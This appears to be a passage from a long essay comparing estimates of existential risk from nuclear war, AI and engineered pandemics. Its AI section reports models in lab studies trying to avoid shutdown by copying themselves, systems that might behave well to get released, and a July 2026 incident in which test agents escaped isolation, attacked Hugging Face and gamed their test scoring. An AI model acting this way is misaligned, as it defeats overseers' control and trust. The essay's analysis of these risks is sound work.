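Grilo then pointed out that, for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998 per cent of the risk, which he would find very surprising. The commenter did not think it would be surprising, and gave the example of a program that is supposed to print random digits but begins with 200 zeros. If the program works, the chance of this is 10⁻²⁰⁰, so almost all of the real chance comes from the possibility of a bug. Similarly, if there is a 1 per cent chance that Grilo has missed something important, and the risk in that case is one in a million a year,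 the total risk is at least 10⁻⁸ a year, about 1,700 times his figure.

Grilo says he has already allowed for this, because his 10⁻⁶ would be far smaller if it weren't meant to cover unknown dangers. But he applies it only to wars that leave the world short of food, so it can't cover a route to extinction that doesn't involve famine. Taking the geometric mean then makes the allowance 93 times smaller.

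The commenter is right that an estimate of 6 in a trillion is overconfident, but it is unclear how far to raise it, because nobody can measure an error that hasn't been found. Grilo is also right that unknown factors can make a war less deadly than expected.

### How much soot reaches the stratosphere

The famine in Grilo's second step would come from nuclear winter. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would send up black soot. Rain and settling would fairly quickly remove any soot that stayed low in the atmosphere. But a very intense fire could push soot up to the stratosphere, or close enough for sunlight to heat it and lift it the rest of the way. It would stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the land below.

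Much of the research on the climate effects of nuclear war comes from a group around Alan Robock and Brian Toon. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) modelled a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive yield of the world's nuclear arsenal, and found significant cooling that lasted for years. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) assumed that India and Pakistan each used 50 bombs and produced about 5 million tonnes of soot. It projected that the soot would take 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting amount, and that 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas would disappear.

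Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disagreed. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they modelled the same kind of war and found only limited, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic. The two groups differ much less on how much smoke the fires would make. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), the Los Alamos team expected about 4 million tons of carbon to go into the air, but not to stay there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how each group models the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows a bomb.

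A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, suggests that each group could be right about some cities. It modelled the fire plumes individually and fed the results into a global climate model. According to ZME Science, it found that fires in dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires confined to suburbs would have little or no effect. The location of the strikes may therefore matter as much as the number of bombs.

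Both sides may also be influenced by their interests. 80,000 Hours counts nine papers that estimate the cooling, six of them with Robock or Toon as an author. Critics often point to the pair's belief that fear of nuclear winter keeps the world safe. The American departments of energy and defence paid for the Los Alamos study, and may prefer to hear that the danger is small. 80,000 Hours finds each group's criticisms of the other's models plausible, and is unsure.

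Grilo converted the two positions into estimates of 31.5 and 2,150 tonnes of stratospheric soot per kiloton of explosive power. With an average city bomb of 121 kilotons, reaching his food threshold would take about 320 bombs on cities at the higher estimate and about 22,000 at the lower. The world had 12,500 warheads in 2023, so if Los Alamos is right, no war with today's weapons could push food production that low.

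This greatly changes how many people a war would kill, but has a much smaller effect on Grilo's estimate of extinction. Using the higher soot figure in his simulation, with his other inputs unchanged, raises the chance of a food shortage from 4.22 per cent to roughly 10 per cent, which would make his famine estimate a little over twice as high.

### From soot to famine

Grilo's food threshold comes from *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), in which Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled crops, livestock and fishing after six hypothetical wars that produced between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. In the largest war, which CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* describes as a week-long exchange of 4,400 weapons, the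 explosions would kill 360 million people and hunger would kill most of the survivors.

Those totals assume that international trade stops and that people adapt very little. Grilo assumes instead that people share food equally, eat the crops now grown for livestock and waste nothing at home. Under those conditions, he reads the study as giving 2,380 kilocalories per person a day with 47 million tonnes of soot and 1,080 with 150 million. He interpolates linearly between those two points to get his threshold of 84 million tonnes. Without international trade, the threshold would be about 10 million. He also thinks the study overstates famine because it leaves out new farmland, hardier crops, greenhouses and foods such as seaweed.

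He is probably right that people would adapt, but we can only guess how well they would do so after losing their governments, fuel and fertiliser. This disagreement hardly matters for extinction, because even the highest estimated death toll would leave more than a billion people alive.

### What the newer reviews add

The US Congress requested an independent review of the science, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not link any particular war to a particular outcome. It proposed that future studies model wars with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and thought countries would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. At Grilo's higher soot figure, the 2,000-warhead war would pass his food threshold if about one warhead in six hit a city.

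The committee found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people respond. Researchers don't know well how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns or how much soot rain would wash out. The National Academies also warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosion to the harvest, which is a reason to distrust any chain of single best guesses, including Grilo's. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That would improve estimates of the likely death toll more than estimates of extinction, which depend on the extreme cases.

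The review has not yet led to much new research. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford in October 2026, says that no federal agency has started a research programme. Toon thinks deaths from environmental damage and social breakdown could approach the world's population, and compares the effects to those of the asteroid that wiped out about 75 per cent of known species 66 million years ago.

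The UN is carrying out its own assessment through a twenty-member scientific panel, which its General Assembly voted to set up in December 2024. According to Nakamitsu, the last UN study was more than forty years old and ignored how even a limited war would disrupt an interconnected world economy. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says the panel will also study effects on society over the following decades. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the work as still under way in November 2026, and the final report is due in 2027.

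### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, replied in the comments on Grilo's post. He agreed that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly and thought Ord's figure was too high as an estimate of that risk. But he said that asking whether today's arsenals could cause extinction leaves out most of the existential risk.

His main worry, which doesn't depend on a severe nuclear winter, is what the survivors would do next. A war could largely destroy Russia and the economies of NATO, including the factories and suppliers that make advanced computer chips. China might then dominate the world while powerful AI was being developed, which could allow one dictator's values to become permanent. A war might also disrupt everyone's defences against biological weapons and lead a government to release a secret arsenal of them.

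Grilo asked for evidence about the bioweapons. He said researchers had done little work on how much it would matter which country developed powerful AI, or on how likely a permanent dictatorship was. He wouldn't be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to such a dictatorship through AI were below 10⁻⁸ this century. Shulman did not think the possibility was remote.

Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent. At that probability, an existential risk of 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war implies that such a war would raise the chance of existential catastrophe by 2 percentage points. 80,000 Hours' estimate of around 0.01 per cent implies a rise of 0.2 points, and Grilo's estimate of 10⁻⁸ implies a rise of only 0.00002 points.

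That last number is very hard to defend, because it requires being almost certain that wrecking most of the great powers would not affect who governs afterwards or how carefully they handle dangerous technology. A rise of 2 points is easier to imagine, but nobody has shown that it is correct. A war could even lower the risk, since destroying the chip industry would delay dangerous AI along with other technology. A plague released during a nuclear war could belong in either the nuclear or the pandemic row of Ord's table, and counting it in both would inflate the total.

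### Whether this is regression to the inscrutable

Grilo says that appealing to such effects "feels a little like a regression to the inscrutable". The history of the subject partly supports him. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes four ways people have feared nuclear weapons would end humanity. In 1942, physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that this was virtually impossible. After the war, people feared that fallout would poison the planet, until they learned that it was limited in area and duration. In the 1970s they feared losing the ozone layer, and in 1983 they began to fear nuclear winter. Scouras thinks some advocates of disarmament have found extinction a more persuasive threat than mere cataclysm. He sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth.

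Shulman's argument differs from that pattern because he isn't defending a high estimate of direct extinction. He said he had long argued that people shouldn't focus on nuclear war as a direct extinction risk. Any account of war would also obviously include its effects on politics. Scouras, who rejects extinction as an outcome, still doubts that the United States could continue as a constitutional republic after even a fairly limited nuclear attack.

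So Shulman has probably identified the right danger, and Grilo is right that its size is unknown. The accusation would be fair against someone who justified a figure of 1 in 1,000 by famine, then dropped that argument and kept the figure on political grounds alone. But it doesn't justify treating the political effects as zero. Grilo himself says that whether his extinction figure is a good guide to the long-run importance of nuclear war is a "crucial consideration", and he would like more research on it.

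### Judging nuclear work by the lives it saves

Grilo concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI instead of nuclear war. He estimates that AI carries 59.8 million times as much extinction risk as nuclear war per dollar currently spent on each. A commenter objected that this relies on a guess at worldwide spending on nuclear risk, about $4 billion a year. Most of that is government money, which can't be used for the same work as charitable money. Philanthropists spend only around $30 million. But the conclusion doesn't depend on Grilo's tiny estimate of extinction risk from nuclear war, because Ord's own estimates put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war.

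Grilo would use standard cost-benefit analysis for nuclear projects, comparing them with other projects by the lives they save. If the risk of extinction is so low, he argues, preventing deaths from nuclear war may not reduce that risk any more cheaply than promoting economic growth or treating disease. Shulman agrees about measures that would protect poor, neutral countries from famine. He would give extra weight to unusually effective ways of preventing nuclear war, because of their indirect effects, but he thinks such opportunities are extremely scarce and that saving present lives should justify most of the spending on them anyway.

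Most of the expected deaths in this calculation come from wars that do not cause extinction. At Grilo's figure, the expected loss from extinction is about one present life every twenty years. But his first two steps also imply a 0.055 per cent chance each year of a war that leaves the world short of food. If such a war killed 5 billion people, the expected loss would be about 2.8 million lives a year. If better sharing of food cut the toll to 1 billion, it would still be about 550,000. At $5,000 per life, the $30 million that philanthropists spend would be as cost-effective as malaria nets if it lowered the risk by about 0.2 per cent in the first case, or 1.1 per cent in the second.

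The best use of the money depends on what would cause the hunger. Grilo thinks that in most nuclear wars the world would grow enough food but fail to get it to the people who needed it, so he prefers efforts to keep trade open over research into foods that grow with little sunlight. A commenter replied that this research could also help keep trade open, because governments that know they can produce such foods have less reason to ban exports. Grilo accepts that in the worst nuclear winters, food production would matter too.

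Grilo thought lobbying for smaller arsenals was the only option that might be more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. He guessed that it was about 50 times as cost-effective, a hundredth of CEARCH's estimate, so the estimates vary widely even when they leave out the distant future. It's also unclear whether smaller arsenals would reduce expected deaths. Scouras warns that they would make the worst possible war less deadly but might also make leaders less afraid of starting one. If halving the arsenals halved the deaths in a war but doubled the chance of war, the expected number of deaths would stay the same.

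## Estimates of existential risk from AI

Ord gives AI the highest figure in his table, 1 in 10, but he broke it down into only two steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered only disasters by 2070 in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power.

His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. A system counts as misaligned if it would seek power in ways nobody intended in situations it will actually meet.

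Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the lowest and highest answers from people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Running product | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% |
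| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | under 1% to 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 98% |

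(The last column leaves out Nate Soares, who merged several steps, and one answer to premise 6 from a reviewer who may have misread it.)

Carlsmith's result is about 5 per cent. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He was least confident about premises 3 and 5. Misalignment is likely because developers train AI by searching for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or fully understanding what those systems aim at. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems unless the systems hid them. On premise 5, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of ending human control.

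Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

### The reviewers' figures

Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities:

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
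| An anonymous computer scientist | no answer | well under 1% | under 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| An anonymous software engineer | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
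| Nate Soares | 95% | merged with 4 and 6 | over 77% |

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest, although everyone had read the same report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that number much too low.

Thorstad gave the technology a 75 per cent chance of arriving, compared with Carlsmith's 65 per cent. But his overall estimate is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mainly because of premises 3 and 5, which together account for a factor of 32,000. Both premises concern the behaviour of systems that nobody had built when Thorstad wrote, so neither man could cite a case that would settle the disagreement. Readers had to rely on their priors, much as Garfinkel predicts for any subject where the evidence is weak.

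Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the total risk at 2 per cent, but they gave very different estimates for the individual premises. Wallace saw only a 10 per cent chance that such systems would exist by 2070, but a 95 per cent chance of very costly failures if the first three premises held. The engineer put the chance of such systems at 90 per cent and the chance of very costly failures at 10 per cent. If such systems arrive soon, Wallace's total should rise to about 17 per cent and the engineer's to only 2.5 per cent. A single figure for AI risk would have hidden this difference, which can be tested over time.

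Thorstad's figure of about 1 in 5 million is hard to defend as a considered probability. If he allowed a 1 per cent chance that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent was right, his own figure would have to be at least 0.05 per cent, more than 2,000 times higher. His figure is also thousands of times lower than the 1 in 600 he later suggested for all existential risks together, so he would have to expect almost all of that risk to come from sources other than AI.

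### How a chain of premises can mislead

Errors in Carlsmith's six probabilities are hard to spot because none of them looks extreme. If each were 1.5 times the correct value, the correct values would be 43, 53, 27, 43, 27 and 63 per cent. These also look reasonable, and nobody could have shown in 2021 that the probability of premise 4 was 65 per cent rather than 43. Yet their product is 0.45 per cent, which is slightly above Garfinkel's total and about an eleventh of Carlsmith's.

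A long chain of premises can also make the overall estimate too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to reduce the product. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and both Soares and Kokotajlo raised it. Kokotajlo's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the overall risk at 65 per cent.

Premises may also be more closely connected than people allow for. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80 per cent chance of being true in a careless world and a 20 per cent chance in a careful one. Someone who ignores the connection will give each premise 50 per cent and put the chance that all three are true at 12.5 per cent. The correct figure is 26 per cent, because the truth of premise 3 is evidence that the world is careless,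 which makes the other two premises more likely.

Some AI disasters fall outside Carlsmith's chain of premises. Lifland put the risk at 30 per cent on those premises, but at 35 to 40 per cent for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Michael Nielsen argues that people focus too much on AI escaping control. He thinks the basic danger is the power that very capable AI would give to anyone who had it, including people who want to build terrible weapons. An obedient system could cause that kind of catastrophe, and Carlsmith's total does not cover it.

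Soares and Lifland also objected that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for humanity to lose control, when one could just as well ask what must go right for it to be safe. If safety requires six things to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of safety is only 26 per cent. Carlsmith tried to guard against these effects by restating his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and by phrasing it in terms of survival. He got a risk of about 5 per cent each time, but he didn't think this proved much because he had grown so used to his original numbers.

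An estimate of 5 per cent can't be more than 20 times too low, but it could be thousands of times too high. That doesn't mean someone who is unsure should choose a much lower figure. The median of the twelve reviewers' totals is just under 3 per cent and the mean is about 17 per cent.

### Thorstad's doubts about AI

Thorstad mainly argues against the singularity hypothesis, which he discussed on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025. This is the hypothesis that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds any human's. People usually expect this because AI could redesign itself. If the first improvement took two months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many improvements would take four months in total (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …). But if the easy improvements came first and each one took a tenth longer than the last, progress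 would slow down even if AI did all the work. Progress speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

Current systems don't settle whether AI self-improvement would produce an acceleration that sustains itself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at finding further changes. This self-improvement doesn't demonstrate such an acceleration.

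Some people reply to Thorstad that they only meant AI will keep improving until it matches humans. He objects that this is a different claim and needs its own defence. Others say they have reasons to worry about AI that don't involve an intelligence explosion, and he has some sympathy with them. He also notes that researchers at Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy have worked on models that support the opposite conclusion to his. He rejects the popular objection that an intelligence explosion can't be discussed because nobody can define intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that any set of tests could replace a definition, and a system that beat everyone on all of them would be hardly less dangerous if it didn't count as "intelligent".

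Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He says he puts less weight on rapid self-improvement than some earlier writers did, so if Thorstad is right to doubt the singularity, most of the six premises are unaffected. The exception is premise 5. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct AI failures fairly easily unless capabilities rose suddenly or many systems kept up a deception for a long time. Slower progress would give people more time to correct failures.

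The singularity matters more to the value of preventing a catastrophe. People who expect a time of perils often say that AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, will become capable enough to protect humanity from everything else. Thorstad replies that only a singularity would produce an AI that capable. If so, someone who argues that AI is dangerous without assuming a singularity may still need to assume one to argue that reducing the danger has astronomical value.

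Thorstad also disputes the reasons for expecting AI to seek power. The standard argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire it. Some researchers have tried to prove this, but a proof that most possible goals favour seeking power wouldn't show which goals training produces. In his review, Thorstad wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. The best reply is that developers can select only for behaviour they can see. A system that behaved well in order to get released would pass the same tests as a safe one, though Carlsmith considered this a fairly specific behaviour and didn't know how common it would be.

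### Grilo's guess from extinct species

Grilo puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0.001 per cent a year between 2025 and 2050. That is about 1.7 million times his estimate for nuclear war. At the same annual rate, the risk over a century would be 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of Ord's figure for AI, though Ord also counts catastrophes that humanity survives.

Grilo again starts from an extinction risk of one in a million a year, which is implied by the lifespan of a typical mammal species. Species often die out when they meet another species they have had no chance to adapt to, and he thinks advanced AI could resemble such a newcomer, with natural selection favouring it over humans. He then guesses that what people know about AI specifically makes the risk ten times higher.

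This starting point averages over all years, which was also its weakness for famine. If AI is like a newcomer, the relevant rate is the one for species that have just met a superior competitor, which is presumably much higher. But no species has ever designed its competitor, so even that rate might not apply to humans. Grilo's figure is as hard to check as those he criticises, because humanity's survival until 2050 would barely test it.

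Grilo also doesn't think it would necessarily be bad if AI outcompeted humans. Aschenbrenner similarly gave premise 6 only 50 per cent because the AI systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Two people could therefore agree on what AI will do and still give different figures for existential risk.

### Surveys of AI researchers

If high estimates came only from people who want to protect a vast future, AI researchers in general should give much lower ones. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed such researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The group asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per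 cent.

AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent for the 1,489 answers. The median doubled from 5 per cent, while the mean hardly moved. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people like round numbers and a modest shift among those near the middle can carry the median from 5 to 10. The researchers answered a year and a half before the most worrying incidents of 2026, so the results can't show how the profession reacted to them.

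The surveys show that people outside the existential-risk field also give estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, so concern for the distant future can't be the only source of such numbers. The surveys are much weaker evidence that the numbers are right. The survey question sets no time limit, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Ord's estimates. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round replied. In 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but within each group, those more worried about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

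Self-selection can greatly affect survey estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the same question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent.

Estimates also depend on how the questions are worded. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so nobody can tell how well calibrated they are.

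For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The answers were close to the latest survey's median, but they aren't an independent estimate, because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this question.

Individual insiders have given much higher figures since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term"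 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

These people know the technology well, but they aren't a representative sample of their profession. Irving was speaking in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, told the same interviewers that the chance was at least 10 per cent. He had earlier answered Carlsmith's narrower question with 9 per cent, so several years of rapid progress don't seem to have changed his estimate much.

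### Whether the danger shrank on inspection

If Thorstad's pattern holds for AI, the parts of the case for existential risk from AI that people can now examine should look weaker than they did in 2021, as happened with climate change. The first three of Carlsmith's premises are now at least partly observable.

The first two premises are now much better supported. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes companies using AI agents to answer email, make sales calls, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses. Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that planning might be unnecessary, because collections of specialised tools could do the same work. But businesses have shown that they want systems that plan. It is less clear whether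 any current system fully meets his definition, which also requires a good understanding of what power over people would bring.

Premise 3 now has somewhat more support. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, from Hindustan Times, reports that models in laboratory studies have learned to seek power and have tried to avoid being shut down, for instance by attempting to copy themselves to another server. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would arise in ordinary use.

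An incident in July 2026 is more informative because nobody planned it. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be an isolated environment, but the agents escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could game it.

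According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), this kind of risk requires some systems to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The agents that attacked a company to find out how a test was scored evidently knew they were taking a test. They also worked together and went far beyond what anyone had authorised.

But the agents' goal was a good score, and they seized access to computers to get it. This fits the theory that power is useful for almost any goal, although it is very different from trying to control people. Premise 3 also requires that safe systems be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. One bad failure doesn't establish that, and there is no count of the agents that stayed within their instructions to compare with the 700 that didn't.

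Nothing so far has come close to satisfying premise 4, which requires a trillion dollars of damage. The July incident may even have made it less likely. Much of Carlsmith's doubt came from his expectation that people would heed warnings from smaller accidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thought this was not enough, since either company could stop on its own. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Soares had predicted that people would respond inadequately even to warnings, and it is too early to say whether he was right.

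There is still no direct evidence for premise 5, the step from serious misbehaviour to a permanent loss of human control. After the July incident, investigators could still read through the agents' messages, so humans were plainly still in charge. The step is supported by argument and storytelling. The best-known story is "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, in which superintelligent systems decide by the mid-2030s that humans are an inconvenience and exterminate them. Thorstad thinks its writers are serious people who could have done better, and that the research behind the story wasn't there when he looked closely. Premise 6 is mostly a question about values, so events are unlikely to settle it.

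The next table shows how much the observable premises matter by treating some of them as certain and keeping the original probabilities for the rest.

| Premises treated as certain | Carlsmith's figures | Thorstad's figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.00002% |
| 1 and 2 | 10% | 0.00015% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 0.15% |
| 1 to 4 | 38% | 0.49% |

The third row goes further than the evidence because it treats premise 3 as certain. Under its assumptions, Thorstad's estimate would rise almost 7,000 times, and Carlsmith's only fivefold. Thorstad's very low total therefore depended heavily on a claim that has since become harder to defend. But his probabilities for the last two premises alone would keep his estimate below 0.5 per cent, even after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage.

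The AI case has so far gone differently from the climate case. Its better-understood parts became more plausible on inspection, and its supporters didn't have to fall back on a new argument, because Carlsmith had already identified premise 5 as a weak point in 2021. The critics are still right that a high estimate requires a step nobody can observe in advance. Climate scientists could study how the Earth behaved when it was much hotter, but AI researchers can't use an earlier civilisation's experience with advanced AI to limit their estimates of the danger.

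The incidents are also weaker evidence of disaster than they may seem. We should expect agents to misbehave if AI will escape control for ever, but also if AI is unreliable and people keep fixing it. Suppose an attack like the one on Hugging Face was certain in the first case and had an even chance of happening in the second. Seeing it should then double the odds of disaster, raising an estimate of 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, and Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2.5 million.

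## Estimates of extinction from engineered pandemics

Ord used his judgement to put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30, the highest figure in his table for any named danger after AI. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reviewed the evidence in Ord's chapter, which includes laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme, the spread of cheap biotechnology and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. Sceptics also know this evidence, and Thorstad found no argument in the chapter that led from it to 1 in 30.

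In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the risk of extinction in three ways and showed their working. They asked readers to treat the results as first guesses, useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

### Three ways to get a number

The simplest method was an informal survey. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie seem to have used these two figures as the ends of their range, so the low end would be an estimate of natural rather than engineered risk. They concede that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe may also be more worried about it than most people.

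Another method starts with the risk of laboratory accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed American research that could make viruses more dangerous, and estimated the annual chance that an accident there would start a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that three-quarters of such research happens outside the United States. This gives a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause human extinction.

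They also extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Deadlier attacks are rarer, and the records roughly follow a power law:

**chance that an attack kills at least x people = x⁻ᵃ**

For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, earlier researchers had estimated *a* at about 0.5, so an attack ten times as deadly is about three times as rare. The chance that an attack kills 5 billion people is then 1/√(5 billion), or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year. For wars, *a* is 0.41. They assumed that a war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of the wars that kill 5 billion people, and that a tenth of those wars would lead to extinction. This gives a risk of 0.5 in a million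 per year.

| Method | Extinction risk per century | Ord's 1 in 30 is higher by a factor of | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | 1.7 to 67 | $0.125 to $5 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | 240 to 670 | $18 to $50 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 420 to 21,000 | $31 to $1,600 |

The highest risk in the table is 12,500 times the lowest. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.01 per cent, close to the extrapolation from past attacks, and the biorisk experts put it at 1 per cent, within the survey's range.

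The estimates differ partly because the methods cover different things. Accidents, terrorist attacks and wars are separate ways a pandemic could start, so it makes more sense to add their risks than to choose between them. But even the highest figures for all three add up to only 0.027 per cent per century, and the survey's 2 per cent is about 74 times that.

The estimate depends most on the share of terrible pandemics that would end humanity. At its upper end, the laboratory method implies 0.8 pandemics per century. If 1 in 10,000 of them ends humanity, the risk is 0.008 per cent, but if 1 in 40 does, the risk is 2 per cent, the same as in the survey. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and excessively conservative, and nobody has the data to settle what the share should be. According to Thorstad, the deadliest outbreak that Gryphon modelled killed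 80 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity.

The Western Abenaki, a Native American people with no immunity to European diseases, lost 98 per cent of their population after several of those diseases arrived at once. The same loss worldwide would leave 160 million survivors. An engineered disease might be worse than any natural one, but to cause extinction it would still have to reach remote communities and kill people with rare genetic resistance.

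### What the money buys

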